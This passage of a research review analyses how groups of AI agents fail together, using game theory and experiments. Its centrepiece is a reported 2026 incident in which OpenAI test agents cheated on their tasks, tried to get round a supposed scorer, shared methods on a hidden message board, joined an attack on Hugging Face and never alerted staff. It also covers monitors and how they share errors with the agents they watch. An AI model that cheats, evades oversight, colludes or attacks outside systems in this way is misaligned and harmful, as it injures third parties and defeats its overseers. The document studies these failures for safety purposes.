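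*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) has the measurement closest to the five-system calculation. Every model in a group failed on the same question about 3% of the time, in both an easier and a harder set of questions. A standard formula that uses only the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.1% and 0.5%. The gap remained with just one model per company. Its size is uncertain because the estimates rest on few questions and, according to the paper, this comparison overstates it. Some questions may also have had wrong answers in the key, which would make every model appear to fail. Even so, pairwise tests can underestimate the chance that every model fails at once.

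Some tasks show less overlap. On 500 practical calculation problems, *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between five models' results, and no two models failed on exactly the same problems. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that an operator should choose the most accurate models if their errors are independent. When errors are not independent, a weaker model that fails on different questions can add more than another strong one. These results all concern mistakes on test questions, so they are only indirect evidence about whether agents would join one another in harmful behaviour.

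### Training, environment and influence

Suppose all ten agents on a cloud platform install the same bad update. Their training may have left them all unable to recognize the problem, they may all have read the same misleading description of it, or nine may have followed the first agent that called the update safe. The operator sees ten approvals in each case, but each cause needs a different remedy.

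Shared training affects agents even when they work separately on different platforms. An operator can reduce its effects by using models that have made different errors, or by adding a check that doesn't rely on a language model, such as a fixed test of the update.

*Shared environment* includes the agents' instructions, tools and data. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, gives the example of a laboratory whose agents all work in one code repository. Anything in the repository that leads one agent to misbehave may do the same to many others. Environment and training can also combine. Nearly every copy of Qwen3-235B skipped its last contribution in the collective-risk game under the standard prompt, but far fewer did so under some other wordings. Giving agents separate sources of information, or different instructions for the same job, reduces the risk that they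 fail together.

*Influence between agents* cannot spread a mistaken approval from one agent to the other nine if each must record its decision before seeing anyone else's. In the measurements of shared errors above, models answered separately, so the figures exclude influence. Connected agents may fail together more often than those figures suggest.

An operator can separate the three causes by experiment. Isolating the agents while keeping everything else the same removes their influence on each other, and then changing the environment too shows which failures come from training. Without such tests, unanimity is hard to interpret. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating it as a possible warning sign in new or ambiguous situations, because agents that share a flaw look the same as agents that have confirmed the right answer.

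### Where similarity helps

Shared failures are bad for backups but can be good for a group that needs every member. If ten agents each fail with probability 0.01, the chance that the group fails is:

| What the group needs | Independent failures | A tenth shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten agents | 0.096 | 0.087 | 0.01 |
| At least eight | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.01 |
| At least one | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0010 | 0.01 |

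When all failures are shared, a group of ten agents is as reliable as one agent. If the group needs all ten, it fails nearly ten times less often than it would if failures were independent, because the agents fail on the same occasions rather than on separate ones. If it needs only eight, it fails almost ninety times more often than it would with independent failures.

Similarity also helps agents match one another's choices, as it did for the two driving models before they learned different rules for emergency vehicles, but they may all choose badly. In a stag hunt, copies that are too cautious will all hunt hare. In a volunteer's dilemma, copies that reason identically may all leave the job to someone else. Similarity is therefore an advantage only when the group needs the same action from everyone and the agents are inclined towards the right one. If they are inclined towards the wrong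 one, there will be no dissenters, who might have stopped the others.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of cybersecurity skills. Each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board that other agents had set up, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

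The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found all three kinds of link between the agents. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single internal research model, and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which led them to look for ways to cheat. Once on the board, they could share results and ask one another for help.

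The agents also shared a belief that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any that showed cheating, but no such check existed. Agents got the idea from a paper describing the test and passed it on through the board. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get around the supposed check. The attack grew out of that effort, since nearly all the agents that joined at its peak hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

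Participation rose quickly from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90% after one agent showed that a first step of the attack worked. The 90% figure covers only the 533 agents that were active during this period and had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them may have taken part only briefly. The overall share was lower, at 700 of 1,200 agents.

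The sharp rise suggests that agents influenced one another, and some of their reasoning supports this. One noted that the attack was outside its task but concluded: "peers doing it. We should continue." But copies of one model that learn of the same success may also pursue it independently. The investigation did not compare connected agents with isolated ones, so it cannot show how much each cause contributed.

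The agents may have cooperated more easily because they were alike. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack the necessary context, perhaps because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Some agents also invented the same kind of mailbox for messages without having seen another agent's version. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) cautions that such parallel inventions could come from shared training, similar instructions or the available tools.

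### Coordinators and followers

Some agents had more influence than others. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This successor sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. Other agents led the attack itself, dividing the work and directing agents to different parts.

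Simon describes this as an emergent hierarchy, but notes that it rested on temporary delegation and that nobody could enforce an order. Agents used words such as "hold" and "veto" to manage shared work, with mixed results. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. Another asked for a wait, but someone overwrote its work anyway.

A group that depends on a few coordinators might collapse without them, but this attack is only weak evidence of such dependence. The investigators identified eleven agents as the attack's main coordinators. All eleven had stopped by early on July 12, and activity fell sharply afterwards. But many other agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and the attack had produced little useful for tricking the scorer. Agents had also replaced coordinators earlier in the incident,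 as the handover to the successor shows.

The agents' willingness to work for the group is harder to explain with the usual models of self-interest. Wijk and colleagues saw no clear free riding. Most agents shared discoveries, though this had no obvious benefit for their own task, and some risked failing that task to run experiments for the others. In some cases the agent had little to lose, because it already thought it would fail. OpenAI had also trained agents to work under the direction of other agents, and according to Anderson, the company believes this training played an important role. Such training could solve the free-rider problem in a group with a good purpose, but here it may have helped a group pursue a harmful one.

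### Why so many agents raised no alarm

A single message to OpenAI's staff might have stopped the attack, which makes raising the alarm a best-shot task that any of about 1,200 agents could have done. Wijk and colleagues searched the agents' records and found that between three and six had considered alerting people, but no agent did. If the agents had decided independently and each had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so would have been about six in a million.

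The 1,200 agents that stayed silent were not independent. If they had been, their silence would imply that each had less than about a 0.25% chance of reporting, at the usual 95% level of confidence. But if most of them stayed silent for the same reason, the result is much weaker evidence than 1,200 separate refusals would be, and it provides little evidence about other models or settings.

Of the few agents that considered an alert, some thought that reporting wasn't part of their task, some saw no easy way to reach a person, and others took their concerns to the message board, which they treated as an authority. These explanations are tentative because they come from an AI summary of a handful of cases. If they are right, adding agents would not have helped much, because the new agents would have had the same instructions and message board, and still no easy way to reach a person. A clear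 route to a human would have removed one of these obstacles. In the earlier experiment with a cheating teammate, where agents had to write a final report anyway, some models exposed the cheating about 90% of the time.

A few agents did object. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, but the others carried on without it. On another occasion, an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. One objection was enough here because the first agent had asked for consent and accepted the answer. No rule required consent for the attack as a whole, so an agent that disapproved could only withdraw.

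These agents were also far from a random sample. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Agents more inclined to report the attack may have been among the tens of thousands that never saw it. The 90% rate of joining therefore does not estimate how ordinary agents would respond to an invitation from their peers. The lack of reports may be partly because the agents that could have reported the attack were breaking the rules themselves.

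OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring systems for these tests and was using models that refused fewer hacking-related requests, so the incident shows how the group behaved without an important outside safeguard and perhaps with weaker internal ones. Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families. The evidence on shared errors suggests that this may not be enough, and that the monitors' mistakes should be compared with the agents' before anyone relies on the monitors.

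It is also unclear how typical the incident was. Simon discusses an earlier case, beginning in May, in which OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to a neglected programming wiki and used it to share answers. He does not count the two cases as independent replications because both groups of agents came from the same developer. Anderson reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate test runs, so the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's models, though that incident seems to have been less serious.

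The investigation had its own common-cause problem, because it relied on one of the models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records, many of them extremely long, so they used copies of that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the material. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records it was reading. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but they are not confident they would have.

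## What changes when the systems learn

The agents that attacked Hugging Face came to that plan over several days, as they tried things, read about each other's results and changed course. A list of equilibria leaves out this process. A group that doesn't start at an equilibrium may never reach one, and where a game has several, the list doesn't show which one learning will lead to.

Learning may not end at an equilibrium. Suppose any one of ten agents can do a daily job, and each chooses the best response to what the others did the day before. If nobody volunteered yesterday, all ten volunteer today. Each has then seen nine others volunteer, so all ten hold back tomorrow. The job gets done every second day, and the group never settles on a single volunteer. If the agents adjusted one at a time, the first would keep volunteering and the other nine would keep holding back.

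### Conversation, training and selection

A group of language models can change in three ways. An agent can adapt within a conversation by reading the record of earlier rounds, without any change to the underlying model. Developers can train a model with rewards, which makes actions that scored well more likely in all later use. Operators can select which models to keep, which changes the group's makeup but not how any model behaves.

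These processes can conflict, because a model that adapts badly may still spread if it earns more than its rivals. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) models learning and selection separately. Two players adjust their behaviour for a number of steps, each by its own learning rule, and selection then compares their payoffs. Selection favours rules that do well early if there are few steps, and rules that do well eventually if there are many. Rules that pursue only the learner's own payoff are often unstable under this kind of selection.

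Selection also does not always produce the most responsive learners. According to *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025), a player in a prisoner's dilemma always does better by responding more strongly to differences in payoff. In a snowdrift game (also called Chicken), a stronger response helps only against an opponent that responds weakly.

### How one low choice spreads

In the weakest-link game, an agent's best response is to match the lowest effort among the others. Suppose nine agents choose 8 and one chooses 5. In the next round, the nine drop to 5, while the tenth rises to 8 because the others had all chosen 8. One round later, all ten are at 5. A single low choice has permanently lowered the whole group's effort, even though the agent that made it immediately tried to correct it.

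A single high choice has no such effect, because it leaves the lowest effort where it was.

Real players move towards the last minimum gradually. Vincent Crawford's 1995 article *Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games* assumes that each player moves part of the way from its own last choice towards the group's last result, with some individual variation. How fast choices fall then depends on how much the players differ and how many there are. If choices vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of ten is typically 1.54 below the average, and the lower of two is only 0.56 below. Players who move halfway to the minimum therefore lower their average by about 0.77 per round in a group of ten and 0.28 in a pair.

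Choices stop falling once all the players pick the same number, so a group stays above the lowest number only if its members converge before they reach it. Copies of one model that choose almost identically from the start would lower their choices very little, which fits their high scores in self-play.

### Rare errors and long waits

Suppose agents respond well to each other but occasionally choose at random. In two 1993 articles, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, showed that as these random choices become rarer, the group spends nearly all of its time in the long run in the states that are hardest to leave by accident. Equilibria among these states are called *stochastically stable*.

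In the earlier stag hunt, stag was the better choice only if a hunter was more than two thirds sure that their partner would hunt stag. Suppose a hundred hunters each play against all the others. If all of them hunt stag, 34 must switch by mistake in the same round before hare becomes the better choice for the rest, while a group hunting hare needs about 67 such mistakes before stag becomes better. When errors are rare, 67 at once are far less likely than 34, so the group spends almost all its time hunting hare, which is the risk-dominant equilibrium. Kandori, Mailath and Rob showed that this holds for two-action coordination games in large enough populations, and Young reached the same result with players who respond to a sample of past play.

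The long run can be extremely long, however. If each of the hundred hunters errs 1% of the time, 34 of them err together less than once in 10⁴¹ rounds. With ten hunters, only four need to err together, which happens about once in 500,000 rounds. A group that starts out hunting stag may therefore keep doing so for as long as it runs.

The weakest-link game has no such protection. In a group of ten, one agent's downward error is enough to pull the group down, but at least nine agents must err upward together to move it up. The lowest effort is therefore stochastically stable in any group of three or more, however little effort reduces an agent's payoff. The group can also fall quickly, because if each of the ten agents errs downward 1% of the time, at least one does so about once every ten rounds.

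The prediction depends on errors being independent and about equally likely in every state. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in 1996 that if error rates may differ between states, any of the game's strict equilibria can be the long-run outcome, depending on the rates. Copies of one model might also err together, and 67 errors could then be about as likely as one. In the model from *Inertial Coordination Games* (2024), players respond to how many others took a risk in the previous period, and the eventual outcome is also closely connected to how fast they learn.

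### The climbing game

Learning can also go wrong when agents have to discover the payoffs by trial. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the *climbing game*, which became a standard example. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. The last column below gives the average reward for each of agent A's actions if agent B picks at random.

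| | B plays b0 | B plays b1 | B plays b2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plays a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| A plays a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| A plays a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |

The best joint action is a0 with b0, worth 11. But early in training both agents explore mostly at random, and a0 looks bad because B usually plays something other than b0. B's averages are −6.3 for b0, −5.7 for b1 and 1.7 for b2, so B also prefers its safest action, b2.

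An *independent learner* ignores the other agent. It keeps one estimate Q for each of its own actions and updates it after each reward r by

Q ← Q + λ(r − Q),

where λ, a number between zero and one, controls how fast new rewards replace old ones. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. Two such learners first drift towards a2 and b2, which yields 5. With A at a2, B discovers that b1 yields 6. With B at b1, A discovers that a1 yields 7. There they stop, because either agent would lose by changing alone. To go back to a0, agent A would need to be about 77% sure that B was playing b0 and not b1.

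Claus and Boutilier also tested *joint-action learners*, which see the partner's actions, estimate the value of every combination of actions, and track how often the partner chooses each of its own actions. These learners can learn that a0 with b0 is worth 11, but they still choose by averaging over what the partner usually does. As a result, they performed much like independent learners in these experiments.

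Claus and Boutilier's *penalty game* shows how the size of a possible loss affects learning. Each of two agents picks one of two good choices or a safe one. They get 10 if they pick the same good choice, a penalty k if they pick different good choices, 2 if both play safe, and 0 otherwise. Against a partner who picks at random, a good choice averages (10 + k)/3 and the safe choice averages 2/3, so the safe choice has the higher average when k is below −8. When k is −100, according to Claus and Boutilier, the agents are virtually certain to settle on the safe choice.

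### Why larger groups find it harder

*Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the climbing game to n agents with three actions each. The reward is n if all of them choose the best action, zero if only some do, and n/2 if none do. When the other agents choose at random, the average reward is n(1/3)ⁿ⁻¹ for the best action and (n/2)(2/3)ⁿ⁻¹ for each of the others. These averages are equal for two agents, but with ten, each inferior action's average is 256 times the best action's. The exponent n − 1 appears here for the same reason as in the condition q^(n−1) > b/a, because the best action earns a reward only if all the other agents choose it too.

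Exploration adds further noise. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, point out that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, at least one explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ten agents that each explore 5% of the time, that probability is about 40%. An agent that sees its reward fall cannot tell whether a partner is exploring, a partner has permanently changed its behaviour, or the environment is noisy. If it adapts too quickly to a partner's exploration, its own change disturbs the other agents.

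Estimating the value of every combination of actions also soon becomes impractical. Seven agents with six actions each have 42 individual action values but 279,936 joint ones.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is *lenient learning*. Early in training, an agent ignores most low rewards, assuming that its partners are still exploring, and it gradually takes more of them into account. Suppose each agent in the climbing game tries an action three times against a randomly acting partner and keeps only the highest reward. For agent A, the expected value of that reward is 6.6 for a0 and 5.5 for a2, and for agent B it is 6.6 for b0 and 5.4 for b1. Both agents now prefer the actions that together earn 11.

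This doesn't work as easily in large groups. In the ten-agent version, an agent that chooses the best action while its partners act randomly sees the full reward once in 19,683 tries, so it needs more than 13,000 tries for an even chance of seeing it. A lenient agent can also mistake luck for quality. If the reward of 7 in the climbing game were instead 14 half the time and zero otherwise, an agent that remembered only its best rewards would prefer it to the reliable 11. Leniency can also be unsafe, because a low reward may represent real damage, which a lenient agent disregards as it learns. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but it is hardly acceptable on a live cloud platform.

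Giving every agent the same reward removes any incentive to gain at the group's expense, but the agents in the climbing game already share a reward and still miss the best outcome. An agent also learns little about its own contribution from a shared reward, because the reward depends on what everyone did. Matignon and colleagues describe work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer on rewards that stay aligned with the group's but depend more on the agent's own actions. One such reward is the difference between the group's result and what it would have been without that agent. Estimating the result without the agent is easy in a simulator but often hard elsewhere.

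A third approach is for agents to anticipate how others will learn. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method called LOLA, in which each agent considers how changing its own behavior will affect the other's next learning step. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents tended to learn to reciprocate cooperation, while independent learners mostly ended up defecting. The method requires a model of the other learner, and an agent can also use it to steer the other's learning selfishly.

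Anticipation helps a pair more than a large group, for the same reason that students playing the weakest-link game in pairs could wait for each other. Suppose each agent's payoff is twice the lowest effort minus its own effort. An agent at 10 whose partner is at 5 gives up 5 by staying at 10 for one more round instead of dropping to 5. The partner then rises to 10, and both receive 10. In a group of ten, nine agents could raise the tenth in the same way, but only if all nine stay at 10.

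*QSIM* (2026), which proposes a newer training method, still uses the climbing game as a hard test and notes that many algorithms get stuck at the safer choices.

### Language models that keep changing their answer

People solve some of these problems by having part of the group keep their choices unchanged. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares people and language models in a game in which 2 to 17 players each submit a number and the total must match a hidden target. Players cannot communicate or see each other's numbers. After each round, they all receive the same feedback, either the direction of the error ("too high") or its exact size ("too high by 25"). They have 15 rounds to reach the target, and each group plays ten games in a row.

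Coordination is difficult because every player tries to correct the same error. If the total for a group of ten players is 10 too low and every player adds 10, the total becomes 90 too high. It would reach the target if each player added 1, or if one player added 10 and the rest did nothing.

On average, human groups corrected 77% of the error they had just seen, while groups of models corrected 139%. If the models overshot by exactly 39% every round, the error would still shrink, so overreaction alone doesn't explain why many groups of models ran out of time. The models also kept changing their numbers when the total was nearly right. In games with exact feedback, no model ever kept one number throughout, but 19% of human players in groups of 10 to 17 did, which left fewer people to coordinate.

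The best model needed fewer rounds than small human groups when feedback gave only the direction (6.7 on average, against 9.3), but more when feedback was exact (5.0, against 4.3). People benefited far more from exact feedback than the model did. They also improved with practice, by 0.6 rounds per game with exact feedback and 0.9 with directional feedback. Most of the models showed no clear improvement over a session, although their prompts contained the results of all earlier games. Mixing different models in one group didn't help, and neither did advice to develop consistent roles.

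Training quickly changed this habit. Maini and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, for keeping its number and giving a coherent reason, and its probability of keeping the number rose from near zero to near 100%. Because the reward did not depend on reaching the target, training pushed the model from changing its number too often towards changing it too rarely. Groups often did best with versions from the middle of training, because a group in which no model changes its number cannot correct an error.

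The four models in the main comparison date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The result is still a warning about training agents one at a time, because how much one agent should move depends on how much the others move. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) similarly found that interaction can overturn models' individual preferences, and that the effect does not change steadily with group size.

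### Which models spread

Selection can favour a model that makes its own group worse off. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their collective-risk games to calculate which of the five models would spread if agents copied successful ones. In their calculation, an agent compares its average payoff with that of another randomly chosen agent and adopts the other's model with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

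where Δ is the other agent's payoff minus its own, and β, set to 1, controls how strongly payoffs matter. New models arrive so rarely that one model has always taken over or died out before the next appears. Games always have six players, but the population they come from can be larger.

| Agents in the population | Risk of loss p | Model with the largest long-run share | Games reaching the target |
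|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | Qwen, 89% | 9% |
| 6 | 0.5 | Qwen, 66% | 28% |
| 6 | 0.9 | Qwen, 47% | 47% |
| 30 | 0.1 | Qwen, 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 0.5 | Gemini, 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 0.9 | Gemini, 100% | 100% |

Choosing a model at random would give a success rate of 75% or 76%. In a population of six, selection therefore made groups less successful at every level of risk. At p = 0.9, 47% of games reached the target under selection, compared with 76% under random choice. The researchers calculated these percentages by weighting each model's success in self-play by its long-run share; they did not observe mixed groups evolving.

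The payoffs at p = 0.9 show why population size matters. When one Qwen copy joins five Gemini copies, it earns 9.5 and each of them earns 9.2, whereas six Gemini copies earn 20 each. If the population is just those five Gemini agents and Qwen, a Gemini agent that compares itself with Qwen adopts Qwen with a probability of about 59%. In a population of 30, most Gemini agents play in groups without Qwen and earn 20. This raises the Gemini average to about 18.1, so the probability of adopting Qwen falls to about 1 in 5,500. Gemini's average is higher than Qwen's payoff even in a population of seven, because some Gemini agents then play without Qwen.

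At p = 0.1, Qwen wins in both populations. Missing the target does little harm at that level of risk, so the low success rate is not a problem in itself. But the agents earn only 19.5 each, compared with the 36 they could expect if nobody contributed.

The outcome depends on which models compete and how strongly payoffs influence copying. Without Qwen, GPT-5.6 Luna wins in the population of six, and without Gemini, it wins in the larger population at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9. When Huynh and colleagues reduced β, the strength of the payoffs' influence on copying, to 0.1, no model in the population of six had a long-run share above 34%. All the payoffs come from the standard prompt.

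### Larger groups under selection

A larger population helped in those calculations, but larger groups can have the opposite effect. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who copy one another's choice of model and instructions. Three models wrote strategies in advance, under instructions to act either collectively or selfishly, and the strategies played in groups of 4 or 64. The researchers measured total welfare from 0% (the worst possible outcome) to 100% (the best).

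| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to selection between groups. If half of all users choose collective instructions, about one in 16 randomly formed groups of four consists entirely of such users, and other users imitate their success. Almost every group of 64 includes selfish members, who earn more than the collective members in the same group.

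Cooperation has done better in studies of two-player games. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperative strategies in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, cooperation lasted through 100 generations of prompts among 50 GPT-4o agents, though its stability depended on who interacted with whom. Both studies used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can respond directly to a partner's defection. In a group of 64, an agent that stops cooperating in response to one defector also punishes the other 62 members.

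Agents' behavior can change over the generations for reasons other than selection. In an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, the more successful half of the agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that the models may have tended to rewrite strategies in one direction regardless of selection, and adds a condition without selection to its own experiment to check for this.

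### Whether reward removes slack

Training or selection on individual payoffs should reduce slack, though not necessarily eliminate it. An agent benefits from doing less work when the result stays the same, but a spare contribution sometimes does change the result. In the earlier example, the platform needs eight successful checks, each check fails 1% of the time, and the platform is worth v to each of ten agents.

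| Agents that check | Platform fails | Value of the last check to the agent that makes it | Value to all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.7% | 0.92v | 9.2v |
| 9 | 0.34% | 0.074v | 0.74v |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.0033v | 0.033v |

If making a check reduces an agent's payoff by 0.05v, agents that learn perfectly from their own payoffs will drop one of the two spare checks. If it reduces the payoff by 0.1v, they will drop both. Rewarding each agent with the total payoff of all ten would preserve one spare check in either case, but would preserve both only if the reduction were less than 0.033v.

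Team reward protects slack only if training includes the failures that the slack is for. The tenth check changes the result about once in 300 rounds. Over 100 rounds of training, the agent that makes this check has a 72% chance of never seeing it matter, so the agent will probably learn that the check is a waste. If nothing fails during training, team reward removes slack just as individual reward does. Team reward also preserves only what it measures, which may be why Avalon-M1's agents came to report less to humans in two scenarios despite their shared reward.

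The selection results test this directly, since Claude's groups had some slack and Gemini's had none. At p = 0.9, a single Claude copy among five Gemini copies earns 18.8, while each Gemini copy earns 19.9. Claude earns less because of the slack, and in populations of 30 its long-run share is almost zero. Gemini wins in those populations, even though a single Qwen copy is usually enough to make Gemini's groups fail.

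Slack also protects an agent that exploits it. A lone Qwen copy earns 20.8 among five Claude copies, which reach the target anyway, but only 9.5 among five Gemini copies, which usually don't. In a large population, Qwen therefore starts with an advantage over Claude and a disadvantage against Gemini. But it would not necessarily replace Claude entirely, because groups with several Qwen copies begin to fail. At p = 0.5, where a lone Qwen copy also earns more than its Claude partners, Qwen's calculated chance of taking over a population of 30 Claude agents is less than one in a billion.

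Selecting whole groups can counteract the pressure on individuals. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts evolved under individual selection collapsed into defection, while those evolved under group selection stayed cooperative. But an operator that compares whole teams in clean tests at p = 0.9 would still choose Gemini over Claude, because those tests leave out the kind of partner that Claude's surplus protects against.

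## What changes when moves are ordered and systems are unequal

Learning takes many rounds, but an operator can change a game within one round by having the agents move in turn. Suppose ten agents play the weakest-link game with two effort levels, L and H, and each sees all earlier choices. If the first nine have chosen H, the last agent does best to choose H too, because it then receives (a − b)H instead of (a − b)L. The ninth agent can predict this, so it also chooses H if the first eight have. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to each earlier agent, so all ten choose H. Everyone choosing L is also an equilibrium when the agents choose simultaneously, but rational agents who move in turn will not reach it.

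The argument assumes that nobody slips. Suppose an agent that means to choose H ends up at L with probability ε. The first agent's effort then pays off only if all the others avoid this error, so it should choose H only if

(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ > b/a.

With ten agents and b/a = 1/2, the error rate ε must be below 0.074. This follows from the earlier condition q^(n−1) > b/a, with q = 1 − ε. Moving in turn removes doubt about what the others intend, but it doesn't protect the first agent from their errors. With a hundred agents, the same b/a and an error rate of 1%, the first agent should choose L, and the rest will follow.

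Agents that move later are less likely to waste effort, because they can see earlier errors and hold back. With ten agents and an error rate of 1%, if the first agent chooses H, it has an 8.6% chance of wasting its effort, while the last agent has no such risk. If they all chose simultaneously, every agent would face the 8.6% risk. The last agent has its advantage only if it sees the result of each earlier check, not just a message that the check has started.

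### Leaders and hidden moves

*Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013) reports an experiment in which one member of each four-person group chose first and the other three then chose simultaneously. The payoffs followed the 1990 experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues, so each player earned 1.30 if all chose 7 and 0.70 if all chose 1. The experiment had 108 participants, and each group played ten rounds.

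| Group | Average payoff | In the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Four players, no leader | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Four players, randomly chosen leader | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Four players, volunteer leader | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Three players, no leader | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Four-person groups without a leader earned slightly less than they would have if everyone had always chosen 1. Groups with a leader earned only a little more, and volunteer leaders did not clearly outperform leaders chosen at random.

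Followers did respond to a good example. In the first round, those who saw the leader choose 7 chose 5.2 on average, compared with 4.2 in four-person groups without a leader and 4.3 in three-person groups. Seeing the leader's choice leaves each follower with two unknown choices instead of three, which in a two-level version of the game lowers the confidence a follower needs in each of the others from 0.79 to 0.71. Members of three-person groups also face two unknown choices, yet they chose lower numbers than the followers did, so the leader's example seems to have done more than remove one unknown.

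Leaders had less to gain from high effort than their followers did. A leader who chose 7 needed every follower to choose at least 4 to match the 0.70 guaranteed by choosing 1. When leaders chose 7, randomly chosen leaders earned 0.64 on average and volunteers earned 0.82, while their followers earned 0.81 and 0.95. Leaders chose 7 in only about a third of rounds. Cartwright and colleagues mainly blame leaders for the modest results, but a leader who cared about their own payoff had little reason to take the risk. An operator could pay the leader a bonus for high effort, or have all four agents move in turn so that the followers no longer have to guess one another's choices.

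Leaders helped most clearly in groups that had already failed. In 37 groups with leaders, the lowest choice fell to 1 at some point. Twelve of these groups later recovered to a minimum of at least 5, each time after a leader had chosen 6 or 7. None of the roughly two dozen groups without leaders recovered to that level. Cartwright and colleagues also mention unfinished work by Coelho, Danilov and Irlenbusch on groups of ten with a permanent leader. Those groups were highly efficient from the start, but stayed that way only if everyone could see the lowest choice from earlier rounds.

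Seeing what other players did matters more than the order of moves. In a 2004 experiment by Weber, Camerer and Knez, three players moved in a fixed order without seeing earlier choices, and chose about one level higher than players who moved simultaneously. *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?* (Li, 2007) replicated this result with groups that stayed together. These players learn what happened in each round, so the first mover can set an example for the next round. When Li reshuffled the groups after every round, the average choice began at 3.3 and fell to about 1.2, and the group minimum was above 1 in only 2 of 30 cases.

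That test had only nine participants and no reshuffled group that moved simultaneously, so reshuffling alone could have lowered the choices. Li's stag hunt experiment, which had 42 participants, includes the missing comparison. Players chose the cooperative action 21% of the time when they moved in a hidden order and 23% when they moved simultaneously. Starting one agent before another therefore probably achieves little unless the second can see what the first has done.

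### Leaving the work to later movers

When one contributor is enough, a visible order of moves gives early movers a reason to do less. Suppose ten agents decide in turn whether to volunteer for a job, and each gains more from having it done than the volunteer loses by doing it. If nobody has volunteered by the last turn, the last agent does best to volunteer. The other nine can predict this, so they hold back.

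If the last agent is reliable, the group does better when agents choose in sequence than when they choose simultaneously. If the last agent fails to volunteer 1% of the time, the job goes undone 1% of the time, just as it would if the operator had assigned it to one agent. The other nine add no protection because they had to choose before they could know whether the group would need them. If the burden of volunteering is a tenth of its benefit, an earlier agent would volunteer only if it thought the later ones would fail more than 10% of the time.

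Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments confirmed their predictions about free riding most strongly when players moved in sequence. Players who chose simultaneously got only partway to the best outcome. Moving in a visible order therefore helped, even though it let some players leave the work to others.

Ordering the moves can be harmful when contributions add up. In a model that Hal Varian published in 1994, two agents contribute to a shared good in turn. Suppose a total of G units is worth 10 ln G to a keen agent and 8 ln G to a less keen one, and each unit costs its provider 1. Alone, the keen agent would provide 10 units and the other would provide 8. If they choose simultaneously, the keen agent provides all 10. If the keen agent moves first, it can provide nothing and rely on the other to provide 8. It prefers this because its payoff is 20.8, compared with 13.0 if it provides 10 itself,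 so the total falls to 8. If the less keen agent moves first, it provides nothing and the keen agent still provides 10.

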